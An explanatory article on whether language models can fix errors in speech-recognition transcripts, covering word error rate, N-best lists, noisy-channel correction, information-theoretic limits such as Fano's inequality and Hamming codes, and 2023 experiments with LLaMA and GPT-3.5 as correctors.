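# Can Language Models Correct Errors in Their Input? Evidence from Speech Recognition and Intent Parsing

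## What does it mean for an output to be better than its input?

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a computing maxim meaning that a program given faulty data will return faulty results, even if the program's own steps are sound. An American newspaper printed the phrase in 1957, in an article on US Army mathematicians and their early computers, and it is traditionally credited to George Fuechsel, a programmer at IBM. The idea is older. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed the first programmable computing machine, recalled in his 1864 memoir that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him about putting wrong figures into the machine: "will the right answers come out?" Babbage wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question.

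Babbage offered the politicians something close to an answer. He wrote that he could build his Analytical Engine so that an operator could stop it in the middle of a calculation, turn every movable figure-wheel to a different digit and restart it, and the next calculation would still be correct. He thought this useless, since the engine should be kept locked behind glass. His example also differs from the politicians' case because the engine had already received the correct input before anyone moved the wheels.

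Large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to continue or rewrite a passage, have made the politicians' question a practical one. When people give such a model a speech transcript with wrong words in it, or an unclear request, the output is sometimes more accurate than the input. The model cannot create information about an utterance from nothing, so the improvement must have a source. Before calling an output more accurate, we also have to decide what it should agree with and which input to compare it with.

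### From an intention to an action

Suppose someone wants the heating in the kitchen lowered and says "turn the heat down in the kitchen". A microphone records the words along with any other sounds in the room. A recogniser (an automatic speech recognition, or ASR, system) turns the recording into a transcript. Another program works out from the transcript what the speaker wants done, and the thermostat does it. If this program is a language model separate from the recogniser, the whole system is called a cascade.

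The reading program usually outputs an intent with slots. The intent is the action the user wants, and the slots are the details that action needs. *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (2019) gives two examples from a set of smart-light commands. "Could you turn the lights on please?" has the intent SwitchLightOn and no slots. "Turn the flat light to twelve" has an intent to set the brightness, with one slot for the room ("flat") and one for the level ("twelve").

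People can express the same intent in different words. Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, released 30,043 recordings of household commands from 97 speakers, each labeled with an action, object and location. The recordings contain 248 different phrases but only 31 combinations of labels. For example, "turn on the lights", "switch the lights on" and "lights on" all have the same labels. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, so a system that lowered the heat in the wrong room would have got no credit for identifying the action and object.

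Errors can enter at every step. Speakers stammer, restart sentences, or say one room when they mean another. Background noise covers part of the sound. Engineers measure the strength of the speech relative to the noise as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise. The recogniser then adds more mistakes. Since it searches for the most probable word sequence that matches the sounds, many of its substitutions will probably resemble what the speaker said, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out. An example is "feet" for "heat".

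Interpretation can fail too. Lugosch and colleagues built a system that mapped audio to intent without a transcript. When its training examples included "bedroom" and "washroom" but not "bathroom", it interpreted "bathroom" as the bedroom, because "bathroom" sounds more like "bedroom" than like "washroom". A program that represents words by their meanings can avoid this error, which suggests that knowledge of language might help.

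### Words spoken, words meant, and the right action

What counts as an error depends on what the evaluator compares the output with. The standard can be the words spoken, including every repetition and "um", or the words meant, which are what the speaker would have said without stumbling. An evaluator can also check only whether the output leads to the right action, whatever its wording.

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) defends the first two as equally valid and shows why neither can replace the other. A writer who stutters while dictating an article wants the transcript "and I got it". A speech therapist who plays the same recording needs "and i got i i got it" to study the repetitions. A language model that improves the writer's transcript by removing the repetitions also removes what the therapist needs.

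### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). It compares the transcript with a reference, a version that a person has checked, and Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, give the formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D, and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted, and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Scoring software first aligns the two texts to minimize the total number of edits. Insertions have no upper limit, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

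In the kitchen example, the reference is the seven-word sentence "turn the heat down in the kitchen". Suppose the recogniser outputs "turn the feet down in kitchen". The table shows scores for that transcript and three other versions of the sentence.

| Text | Edits against the reference | WER | Request intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn the feet down in kitchen | "heat" becomes "feet"; one "the" missing | 2/7 (28.6%) | no |
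| turn down the heat in the kitchen | "down" inserted after "turn"; "down" missing after "heat" | 2/7 (28.6%) | yes |
| turn the heat down in kitchen | one "the" missing | 1/7 (14.3%) | yes |
| turn the feet down in the kitchen | "heat" becomes "feet" | 1/7 (14.3%) | no |

If a language model received the recogniser's text and wrote "turn down the heat in the kitchen", it would recover the request completely but leave the WER unchanged. It would have made two repairs (wrong words made right) and done an equal amount of damage (right words made wrong), though no listener would object to the damage. The two versions that score 1/7 show the opposite problem, because they have the same WER but only one works as a command.

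Published examples also show that word error rate (WER) can miss differences in meaning. Peyghan and colleagues imagine a recogniser that turns "The cat sat on the mat" into "A cut start in a math". One corrector produces "A cat sat in a mat" and another "The cut start on the math". Each leaves three errors in six words, but only the first restores "cat", "sat" and "mat". *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from recorded talks in which the speaker says "you have not changed the story". A transcript that drops "not" reverses the meaning but gets a WER of 8.33%, which is better than the 16.67% for one that keeps "not" and adds "uh, well" at the start.

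The score also depends on which of the two kinds of reference the evaluator uses. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compares pairs of transcripts of the same audio, one with all the hesitations and one without, that share every content word. Scored against each other, the pairs differed by 3.7% WER on a set of TED talks and by 12.1% on AMI, a set of recorded meetings. On the talks, changing only the reference moved the WER of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, from 5.7% to 7.3%, while the share of content words it lost stayed at 3.8%. On the meetings, about 60% of the reported WER came from differences in style. A language model that only tidies transcripts of conversational speech can therefore raise or lower WER by several points without recovering any words, so a result on such speech is hard to interpret unless the kind of reference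 is specified.

The ranking of recognisers also depends on whether they are scored against the words meant or the words spoken. Toyin and colleagues ran eleven recognisers on 3,430 recordings from people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary model came first against the words meant, with a WER of 13.85%. It scored 21.95% against the words spoken, where a different NVIDIA model, only fifth on the words meant, came first with 17.20%. Toyin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' designs. Canary chooses each piece of text partly on the basis of the text before it, so it can smooth over a stretch of uncertain sound, while the other model relies more heavily on the sound at each moment. Smoothing can also introduce errors. When a speaker said "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff", Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". The recogniser therefore makes some repairs and some errors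 of its own before any separate language model receives the text.

Several groups have tried to score meaning directly. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, measure the share of utterances whose transcript no longer preserves the speaker's intent. Shortening "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" to "Let's open the window?" gives a WER of 42.9% but doesn't count as an error on their measure. Garbling the software's name in "Try Qwen3-ASR to get the transcript!" does count, despite a WER of only 16.7%, because an assistant could no longer tell which program to run.

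The language models that serve as judges in these schemes vary in quality. Gu and colleagues tested how well several judges matched the majority vote of five human annotators on which transcript errors mattered. Their method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.843. Another language-model judge found nearly all the harmful errors, but about 70% of the errors it marked as harmful were harmless according to the annotators. WER is crude, but anyone can recompute it and get the same number, which helps explain why most experiments on correction still report it.

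### What the recogniser leaves out

A speech recogniser usually produces more transcripts than the one it displays. It builds text piece by piece, and at each step it keeps several of the most probable partial transcripts and drops the rest, which is called beam search. The finished transcripts, ranked by probability, form the N-best list. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) built *HyPoradise*, a public collection of these lists paired with correct transcripts, by keeping 60 partial transcripts during the search and saving the five most probable distinct results.

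Lower-ranked candidates can be right where the first is wrong. On LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, Chen and colleagues found that 14% of the time, the second candidate had a lower WER than the first. When the first candidate had a word or word-piece wrong, the second had it right 34% of the time.

The N-best oracle is the error rate that results from always choosing the candidate closest to the reference. A working system can match it only by luck, since finding the closest candidate requires the reference, but no method that only chooses among the candidates can have a lower error rate. This limit applies to rescoring, the traditional use of a language model in speech recognition, in which the model assigns each candidate a probability and the system outputs the most probable one.

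Suppose the list for the kitchen command holds three of the texts in the table: "turn the feet down in kitchen", "turn the heat down in kitchen" and "turn the feet down in the kitchen". The N-best oracle is then 1/7, because the best candidates each have one error against the seven-word reference. Every word of the reference occurs somewhere in the list, so a program that took "heat" from one candidate and "in the kitchen" from another would make no errors. The compositional oracle, as Chen and colleagues call it, is the lowest error rate attainable by combining pieces of the candidates. Generative error correction, in which a language model writes a new transcript from one or more candidates, can in principle reach that level and can also supply a word that no candidate contains, but Peyghan and colleagues warn that the model may write plausible words that nothing in the audio supports.

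How much the model has learned about the task beforehand also varies. In zero-shot use, it receives an instruction and the recogniser's output, with no examples. In few-shot use, it also receives a handful of recogniser outputs with their correct transcripts. In fine-tuned use, engineers adjust the model's parameters, or a small added set of them, on many such pairs; *HyPoradise* supplies 316,881 for training. A zero-shot gain is evidence about what the model had already learned from ordinary text. A fine-tuned model may have learned the typical errors of one recogniser, which is useful in a product but is weaker evidence about language models in general.

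### Better than which input?

In the weakest sense, an output is better than its input if it is better than the recogniser's top transcript, the one an ordinary user would have seen. A system can achieve this by choosing the second candidate when that one is better. The language model helps by estimating which words are likely, but the correct words were already in the recogniser's output.

A model cannot beat the best candidate in the list by selection alone. It must combine pieces of several candidates or add words from outside them. To tell which happened, an experimenter must also compare the result with the compositional oracle. An error rate below the oracle's means that the model supplied correct words that were nowhere in the list.

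Taking the right action from a wrong transcript is a different kind of success, and WER measures it poorly. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which a lower WER did not necessarily improve results in tasks that use the transcript. Here the evaluator checks the intent and the slots, and the transcript may keep its errors. This test is close to what users care about, but, as Gu and colleagues point out, it can miss a change of meaning that does not affect the task. For example, if the speaker adds "I'm not well" and the transcript drops the "not", the thermostat will still respond correctly.

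The test can also be too easy. "Turn the heat down in kitchen" is missing "the", but any competent parser will act on it correctly without repairing it, because "the" fills no slot. "Turn the feet down in the kitchen" does test recovery, because the program has to infer "heat" from the rest of the sentence and from what the devices in a house can do. A success rate over all faulty transcripts mixes the two kinds of error, and it becomes a worse measure of recovery as the share of harmless errors grows.

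## Why is correction possible, and how does a language model differ from an error-correcting code?

Most people who read the transcript "turn the feet down in the kitchen" will guess, without hearing the recording, that the speaker said "heat". They know that people ask a home assistant about heat far more often than about feet, and that the two words sound alike, so a recogniser could easily write one for the other. Neither fact would be enough alone. For example, people also ask for the lights to be turned down, but a recogniser is unlikely to write "feet" for "lights".

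Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable links, combines the two kinds of knowledge in one rule. It also sets limits on every corrector, including a language model. Engineers have used it to design codes that, unlike any natural language, come with a guarantee.

### The noisy-channel rule

The rule grew out of work on telegraph and telephone lines. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a source that selects one message from a set of possible messages, a channel in which noise may alter the signal, and a receiver that must work out the message from the signal it receives. Shannon cared that the source could have selected a different message, but the meaning of the message played no part in the theory.

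Let x be a message that the sender might have sent, and y what the receiver got. The receiver wants the x with the highest probability given y. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives

P(x | y) = P(x) P(y | x) / P(y)

P(y) is the same for every candidate x, so it cannot affect which one wins. The receiver can drop it and choose the x that maximizes

P(x) P(y | x)

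P(x) is the prior, which is what the receiver knows about likely messages before this one arrives. P(y | x) is the channel model, the probability of receiving y when x was sent.

Suppose 2% of the requests to a home assistant are "heat down" and 0.01% are "feet down", perhaps from people with adjustable beds. The recogniser transcribes "heat" as "feet" 5% of the time, and transcribes "feet" correctly 90% of the time. The table shows the rule applied to these invented numbers, and then to an exercise-coaching app.

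| Setting | Candidate message | Prior | Chance that the recogniser writes "feet" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home assistant | "heat down" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Home assistant | "feet down" | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Exercise coach | "heat down" | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.000025 |
| Exercise coach | "feet down" | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

In the home, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the speaker said "heat", so the rule changes the transcript. In the exercise app, the odds are 360 to 1 for "feet", so the rule leaves the same transcript alone. The recogniser is equally reliable in both settings, and only the prior differs.

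The home figure combines two opposing ratios. The transcript favors "feet" by 18 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.05), while the prior favors "heat" by 200 to 1. Changing "feet" to "heat" is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only where requests about heat are more than 18 times as common as requests about feet. Even in the home, odds of 11 to 1 mean that about one change in twelve damages a correct transcript.

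### Speech recognition and spelling correction

The phrase "language model" comes from this rule. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Frederick Jelinek (2009) recalled how the research group he ran at IBM applied the rule to speech in the 1970s. He and a colleague, Lalit Bahl, had both written doctoral theses on information theory, and they treated a spoken sentence as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. If W is a string of words and A is the recorded sound, the recognizer should output the W that maximizes P(A | W) P(W). The group called P(A | W) the acoustic model and P(W) the language model.

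Jelinek broke the prior down into a product, with one factor for each word:

P(W) = P(w₁ | h₁) P(w₂ | h₂) ... P(wₙ | hₙ)

The history hᵢ is everything that comes before word wᵢ. There are too many possible histories to count, so the IBM group kept only the last two words. Many three-word sequences still never occurred in the training text, and a simple count gave them a probability of zero, so the recogniser would fail whenever somebody said one. The group solved this by mixing in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. Today's large language models also predict each word, or piece of a word, from its history, but can use thousands of preceding words.

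Spelling correction shows how much each factor of the rule contributes. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) described a program that ranked possible corrections for a mistyped word in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. Its prior was the frequency of each word in 44 million words of Associated Press news. Its channel model was a set of tables of how often typists dropped, added, replaced or swapped particular letters. To fill the tables, the program first treated all these errors as equally likely, corrected the typos in the news text, counted the errors its corrections implied, and repeated this with the new counts.

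Kernighan and colleagues then took typos with exactly two candidate corrections and asked three judges to choose between them. In 332 cases, at least two judges agreed on a candidate. The program matched the majority in 87% of these cases, compared with 80% when it ignored the prior and 77% when it used only the prior. Always choosing the alphabetically first candidate matched the majority in 52%. The individual judges scored between 97% and 99%, but unlike the program, they had seen the surrounding text.

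One of the hardest typos, in "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour", shows why that text matters. The correct word was "actress", but the program gave "acres" 45%, "actress" 37% and "across" 18%. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) repeated the calculation with the same counts of typing slips but took word frequencies from a different collection of American English, and "across" narrowly beat "actress". When they also counted how often each word follows "versatile" and precedes "whose", the context favored "actress" over "across" by about 210 to 1, and the rule chose "actress".

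The 1990 program received only words that a spelling checker had already rejected, an advantage that a transcript corrector lacks. Jurafsky and Martin report estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors produce another valid word, such as "minuets" for "minutes", which a dictionary cannot catch. Nearly all of a recogniser's errors are of this kind, so a corrector has to consider that any word may be right or wrong. The rule can handle this by including the word as written among the candidates, with a high probability, such as 95%, that a writer who meant that word would write it correctly.

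Even then, Jurafsky and Martin warn, a simple noisy-channel corrector tends to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with common ones. More careful systems change a word only if the replacement is more probable by a set margin. A home assistant that required odds of 20 to 1 would leave "feet" alone, which would prevent some wrong changes but also miss the more frequent correct ones.

A large language model that corrects a transcript estimates the probability of each next word of the corrected text given the transcript, the instructions and the words it has written so far. This amounts to estimating P(x | y) directly, without multiplying a separate prior and channel model. The result is good only if the training data and the prompt accurately reflect what people say in this setting and which mistakes this recogniser makes. An instruction that mentions a thermostat can therefore change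 the correction even though the transcript stays the same.

### Accuracy can rise while information falls

The improvement might seem to break a mathematical law. Let X be the speaker's intent, T the transcript and Y the corrector's output. The mutual information I(X;T) measures, in bits, how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about the intent on average. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The data processing inequality states that

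I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;T)

if the corrector has no source of information about this particular request except the transcript. The proof is short. The information that T and Y together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;T) + I(X;Y | T) = I(X;Y) + I(X;T | Y)

The vertical bar means "once the receiver knows". The corrector works from T alone, so its output tells a receiver who already has T nothing more about X, and I(X;Y | T) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T). Using a larger model, a longer chain of reasoning or a random choice among several answers does not change this result.

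Accuracy is different from information, though. Suppose 20,100 of the home requests above comprise 20,000 for "heat down" and 100 for "feet down", and the recogniser always writes one of the two words. It changes "heat" to "feet" in 1,000 requests and "feet" to "heat" in 10, so 19,090 of the raw transcripts, or 95.0%, are right. The noisy-channel rule then changes every "feet" to "heat". This corrects 1,000 transcripts and makes 90 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy to 99.5%.

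The output is now always "heat", so it gives no information about which of the two requests the speaker made. The raw transcript gave about 0.017 bits per request. The corrector has discarded this information and become more accurate overall, but it now gets every request to lower the feet wrong.

Shannon pointed out in 1948 that accuracy is not the same as information. If noise is so strong that the received bits have no connection with the sent ones, about half will still be right by chance, but a receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. According to lecture notes from MIT, channel errors add unwanted information about which symbols changed, and a good decoder discards it while keeping the original message.

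Correction can raise accuracy because the raw transcript is usually not the best estimate of the speaker's intent that can be made from it. A corrector can make a better estimate by taking into account how common each request is. It learns this from earlier requests or from general text, so it adds no information about this particular speaker. If the recogniser's output were already the most probable message given the transcript, no corrector using only that transcript could make it more accurate on average.

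A corrector can undo some errors completely. Shannon called a change that always happens in the same way "distortion" and reserved "noise" for changes that vary from one occasion to the next. A receiver can reverse distortion if no two messages produce the same signal. If a recogniser always wrote "Muir" as "Moore", for example, a corrector given that rule could restore the name in an office with a Muir and no Moore. In an office with both, the two names would be indistinguishable in the transcript.

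Extra context can distinguish intents that the transcript alone cannot. If the corrector can also see some context C, such as the speaker's contact list, the limit becomes I(X;T,C), the information that the transcript and context together provide about the intent. This is never smaller than I(X;T), and it is larger whenever the context narrows down the intent further. If the transcript reads "call Ann Moore" and the contact list contains Anne Muir but nobody called Moore, the speaker almost certainly meant Anne Muir.

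Shannon also considered an observer who sees both the sent and the received message and transmits corrections over a separate channel. The receiver can remove practically all the errors only if this channel can carry at least as much information as the noise destroyed. A contact list serves as such a channel, although nobody wrote it to correct transcripts, and it doesn't help when the uncertain word is a room rather than a person's name.

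Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, found that context is hard to use well. They extended the 1990 spelling program to take neighboring words into account. Most word combinations in a new text had never occurred in their data, so they had to estimate the probability of contexts they had not seen. Some estimation methods were useless, but one produced a significant improvement. Church and Gale expected each added source of knowledge to improve performance further, provided it was new and independent. A second language model trained on much the same text as the recogniser may not meet that condition.

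The inequality also applies to the recogniser, because it processes audio into text. If the recogniser passes on only its top transcript, which engineers call a hard decision, the corrector cannot recover the extra information in the audio or the rest of the N-best list.

### A floor under the error rate

Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate based on how much information is missing. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest tool for proving limits of this kind and still perhaps the most versatile. These limits don't depend on the algorithm, so they apply to any language model, including future ones.

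Suppose a system must choose among M intents and gets a fraction p of them wrong. Let H(X | T) be the average uncertainty about the intent that remains after reading the transcript, in bits. The inequality is

H(X | T) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), known as the binary entropy, is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with probabilities p and 1 − p.

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the average number of bits needed to tell the true intent to someone who has only the system's guess. Saying whether the guess is wrong takes h(p) bits on average. If it is wrong, saying which of the other M − 1 intents is correct takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. Together, the two statements remove all the remaining uncertainty, so they must contain at least H(X | T) bits on average.

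If a customer-service assistant must identify one of 77 equally probable intents, the uncertainty before the customer speaks is log₂ 77, or about 6.27 bits. If the transcript removes all but one bit of that uncertainty, no program working from these transcripts can have an error rate below about 9%. At p = 9%, h(p) is 0.436 and p log₂ 76 is 0.562, which add up to almost exactly 1, and at any lower error rate the sum would be less than 1. Textbooks often simplify the formula by replacing h(p) with its maximum value, 1. In this example the simplified version gives a minimum error rate of zero, which is correct but doesn't rule out any error rate.

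The real error rate may be far above the 9% floor. If every transcript narrowed the choice to two equally likely intents, the remaining uncertainty would also be one bit, yet the best possible program would be wrong half the time. It would reach 9% only if one intent had a probability of 91% and the other 76 shared the rest equally. For a slot such as a temperature, the relevant measure is the probability that an estimate lands within a chosen distance of the truth. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the bound to this probability.

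A better model can bring a system's error rate closer to its floor, but lowering that floor requires more information about the request, for example from the contact list or from a question to the user.

### A code with a guarantee

A sender who expects noise can add redundancy, which means sending more symbols than the message needs. The simplest method is to send every bit several times and let the receiver take a majority vote. MacKay (2003), in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, explains a method that needs fewer extra bits, the (7,4) Hamming code.

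The code turns four message bits into seven by adding three parity bits. Each parity bit belongs to a group with three of the message bits, and the sender sets it so that the group contains an even number of 1s:

- Bit 5 goes with bits 1, 2 and 3.
- Bit 6 goes with bits 2, 3 and 4.
- Bit 7 goes with bits 1, 3 and 4.

The message 1000 becomes 1000101. Suppose noise flips bit 2, so 1100101 arrives. The receiver counts the 1s in each group and finds three in the group of bit 5, one in the group of bit 6 and two in the group of bit 7. The groups of bits 5 and 6 have odd counts, so they fail the check. Only bit 2 belongs to both of these groups and not to the group of bit 7. The receiver flips it back and recovers the message.

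This works for a flip in any position, including the parity bits, because each of the seven bits belongs to a different combination of groups. The correction also has a geometric explanation, based on how far apart the valid seven-bit strings, or codewords, are. There are sixteen codewords, one for each possible message, and any two differ in at least three places, so the code has a minimum distance of three. After one flip, the received string differs from the sent codeword in one place and from every other codeword in at least two, so the nearest codeword is always the right one.

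The code cannot correct two flips. If noise changes bits 3 and 7 of 1000101, the receiver gets 1010100. The groups of bits 5 and 6 fail, as they did when only bit 2 was wrong, so the receiver flips bit 2 and outputs 1110100, the codeword for 1110. This "correction" has added an error. The output now differs from the original in three places, and two of the four message bits are wrong. All three checks pass, so the receiver cannot detect the mistake. MacKay shows that every pattern of two flips leads the receiver to output a codeword with three wrong bits.

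The failure goes undetected because every seven-bit string is either a codeword or one flip away from one. Each of the sixteen codewords forms a group of eight with its seven one-flip neighbors, and sixteen times eight is 128, the total number of seven-bit strings. The receiver can therefore match any string to a codeword and never has grounds to declare one unreadable.

A receiver can also use the same code only to detect errors, and ask the sender to repeat any string that fails a check. Codewords differ in at least three places, so one or two flips cannot turn one codeword into another, and the checks catch every such error. But the receiver must then ask for a repeat even after a single flip, which it could have corrected itself.

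Errors are easier to repair when their positions are known. An erasure is a missing symbol whose position is known. If bits 3 and 7 of the same codeword arrive blank (10_010_), 1000101 is the only codeword that fits, and the code can fill in any two erasures this way. In an example from Shannon, a line carries 1,000 random bits a second and flips 1% of them. The line loses 81 bits of information a second because the receiver can't tell which bits are wrong. If the same bits arrived blank, the loss would be only 10.

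An ordinary transcript doesn't mark which words are wrong, so a language model has to find the errors before it can correct them. Marking the doubtful words would help, but less than marking doubtful bits helps an error-correcting code. Flipping a bit that is known to be wrong corrects it, whereas a word that is known to be wrong has thousands of possible replacements.

An engineer can calculate how often the Hamming code will fail to correct errors. If the channel flips each bit independently with a probability of 1%, about 0.2% of blocks have two or more flips. At 10%, about 15% of blocks do, and MacKay finds that roughly 7% of the message bits are still wrong after decoding.

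Better codes exist, and Shannon proved how good they can get. His channel coding theorem states that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate of transmission below which some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes and above which no code can. According to MacKay, it was widely believed at the time that errors could approach zero only if the rate did too, because the sender would have to add so much redundancy. A channel that flips 10% of its bits has a capacity of about 0.53 message bits per transmitted bit. The Hamming code's rate is 4/7, or about 0.57, which is slightly too high for that channel, so even the best possible code at this rate would leave some errors.

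Shannon proved the theorem without constructing a good code. He showed that the average error over a large family of random codes could be made very small, and concluded that at least one code in the family must do as well as the average. The codes have to work on long blocks, in which the proportion of flipped bits is almost certain to be close to its expected value. The theorem is therefore useful to a sender who can choose the code in advance and wait for a long block, but someone who says "turn the heat down" does neither.

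### The redundancy of English

Ordinary language is redundant too. In 1948, Shannon estimated that English is about 50% redundant, counting patterns of up to roughly eight letters. This means that about half of a text follows from the structure of the language. His 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, included longer patterns and raised the estimate to roughly 75%.

The new estimate came from a game in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. In another test, where the person knew the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon calculated from such results that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. It would carry 4.76 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally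 likely and independent.

Shannon thought that this redundancy would protect messages fairly well. Telegraph companies could have saved about half their transmission time by removing it, but leaving it in let readers reconstruct many wrong letters from context. He suggested that English was "probably not a bad approximation to the ideal" in many cases. A language model is well suited to using this redundancy because its training consists largely of predicting text. It can sometimes repair far more than one symbol in seven, since a familiar phrase may be recognizable with half its words wrong.

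But the 75% is an average, and the protection is uneven. One of Shannon's passages contained the words "reading lamp on the desk shed glow on". The person guessing got every letter of "lamp" right after seeing "reading", but missed every letter of "shed". If noise had wiped out both words, a reader could have restored "lamp" easily but would have had little chance with "shed". Spoken commands have the same problem, because the grammar is predictable but the slots often are not. In "set the alarm for six fifteen", the time matters most, but if the user had actually said "six fifty", nothing else in the sentence would show the recogniser's mistake.

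A code designer avoids this by keeping all the valid messages far apart, but many valid English sentences differ by only one letter, such as "I can't find my cat" and "I can't find my hat". As a code, English therefore has a minimum distance of one, so even a single wrong letter is not guaranteed to be detected, let alone corrected. Changing one word can also turn a valid request into another, as with "turn the heat up" and "turn the heat down". No language model, however capable, can therefore have a correction radius, which is a number of errors that it will always repair in any message.

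Shannon noted that redundancy works well only if it suits the particular noise. The words pilots use for spelling, such as "Alfa, Bravo, Charlie", were chosen to stay distinct over a bad radio link. Everyday vocabulary developed without regard to speech recognisers, which tend to make mistakes where words sound alike. A recogniser has usually also used the regularities of language to interpret the sounds, so the errors that remain often form plausible sentences. A second model that relies on the same regularities will be least likely to detect those errors.

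When a correction fails, both a code and a language model can output something that looks valid. The string 1110100 passes every parity check, and "turn the heat down" is fluent English even if the speaker was talking about an adjustable bed. The engineer who chose the Hamming code can calculate from the noise level how often this will happen, and can switch to detection if it happens too often. With a language model, the nearest substitute is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kernighan and colleagues found that such estimates followed actual accuracy fairly well for the 1990 spelling program, but they had trained and tested it on the same kind of news text. If the exercise coach used the home assistant's prior, it would change "feet" to "heat" at apparent odds of 11 to 1 in favor, when the true odds were 360 to 1 against.

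## Do language models lower the error rate of speech transcripts?

Unlike an error-correcting code, a language model isn't guaranteed to correct errors up to a set number, so only experiments can show whether its changes to a transcript fix more errors than they add. In a typical experiment, researchers transcribe recorded speech with a recogniser, have a language model correct the output, and compare the word error rate (WER) before and after. Language models have lowered WER in many of these tests, in some by a third or more, and have raised it in others. The result depends largely on how accurate the recogniser already was, how many of its candidate transcripts the language model receives, and how well the model handles the language being spoken.

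### From a list of candidates to a new transcript

In generative error correction, the recogniser's beam search produces an N-best list of candidate transcripts, usually five. A program puts the list into a prompt that instructs the language model to correct the errors and return only the transcript. The model writes its answer piece by piece, using the whole prompt and the words it has already written. It can therefore copy a word that the candidates share, choose between words where they differ, or write a word that none of them contains.

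*Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a recogniser's three best guesses at a sentence were "he grasped the little passing", "he grasped the little parcel" and "he grasped the little puzzle". ChatGPT returned the one with "parcel". The guesses differ only in the last word, so together they show where an error is likely to be, which a single transcript would not.

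Rescoring makes more limited use of the same list, because the language model scores each candidate separately. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that fall between rescoring and free writing. In one, ChatGPT read the whole list and selected a candidate. In the other, it wrote freely, and a program output the candidate closest to its text. Like rescoring, neither method can do better than the N-best oracle. Free writing can, but, as *HypR* (2023) points out, a corrector without access to the audio may introduce new errors.

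### The experiments of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested generative correction on candidate transcripts from Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on 680,000 hours of speech from the web. As the corrector, they used LLaMA-13B, which Meta had trained on publicly available text. They added a small set of parameters to LLaMA-13B and fine-tuned those on candidate lists and correct transcripts from each kind of speech. For comparison, they trained a conventional language model on the same correct transcripts and used it to rescore the candidates. The table shows the WER on seven of their eight test sets.

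| Speech | Whisper alone | Rescoring | Fine-tuned LLaMA | N-best oracle | Compositional oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business news, read aloud | 4.5% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Airline queries | 8.3% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Speech in noisy places | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| TED talks | 8.5% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Accented English | 14.8% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 11.4% | 7.9% |
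| Telephone calls | 15.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| BBC programs | 10.1% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 2.6% |

LLaMA did better than rescoring on every set, and on four of them its WER was lower than any method that only selects from the lists could reach. Its WER was never as low as the compositional oracle's, so these figures don't show whether it added correct words from outside the lists or only recombined what was in them. The largest gain was on airline queries, which are much alike. Fine-tuning probably taught the model how such queries are usually worded and transcribed, as well as how to correct errors. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B did not improve the noisy or the accented speech, and its results on most of the other sets were unstable.

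GPT-3.5, the much larger model behind ChatGPT at the time, could do the task without fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues gave it candidate transcripts from a second recogniser, WavLM, which they had tuned on audiobooks and then applied to other kinds of speech. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 lowered the WER on ten of eleven test sets, but only slightly, for example from 9.0% to 8.5% on one set of business news. With ten examples, the WER fell on all eleven sets, including to 7.1% on that business news set, and was below the N-best oracle on six.

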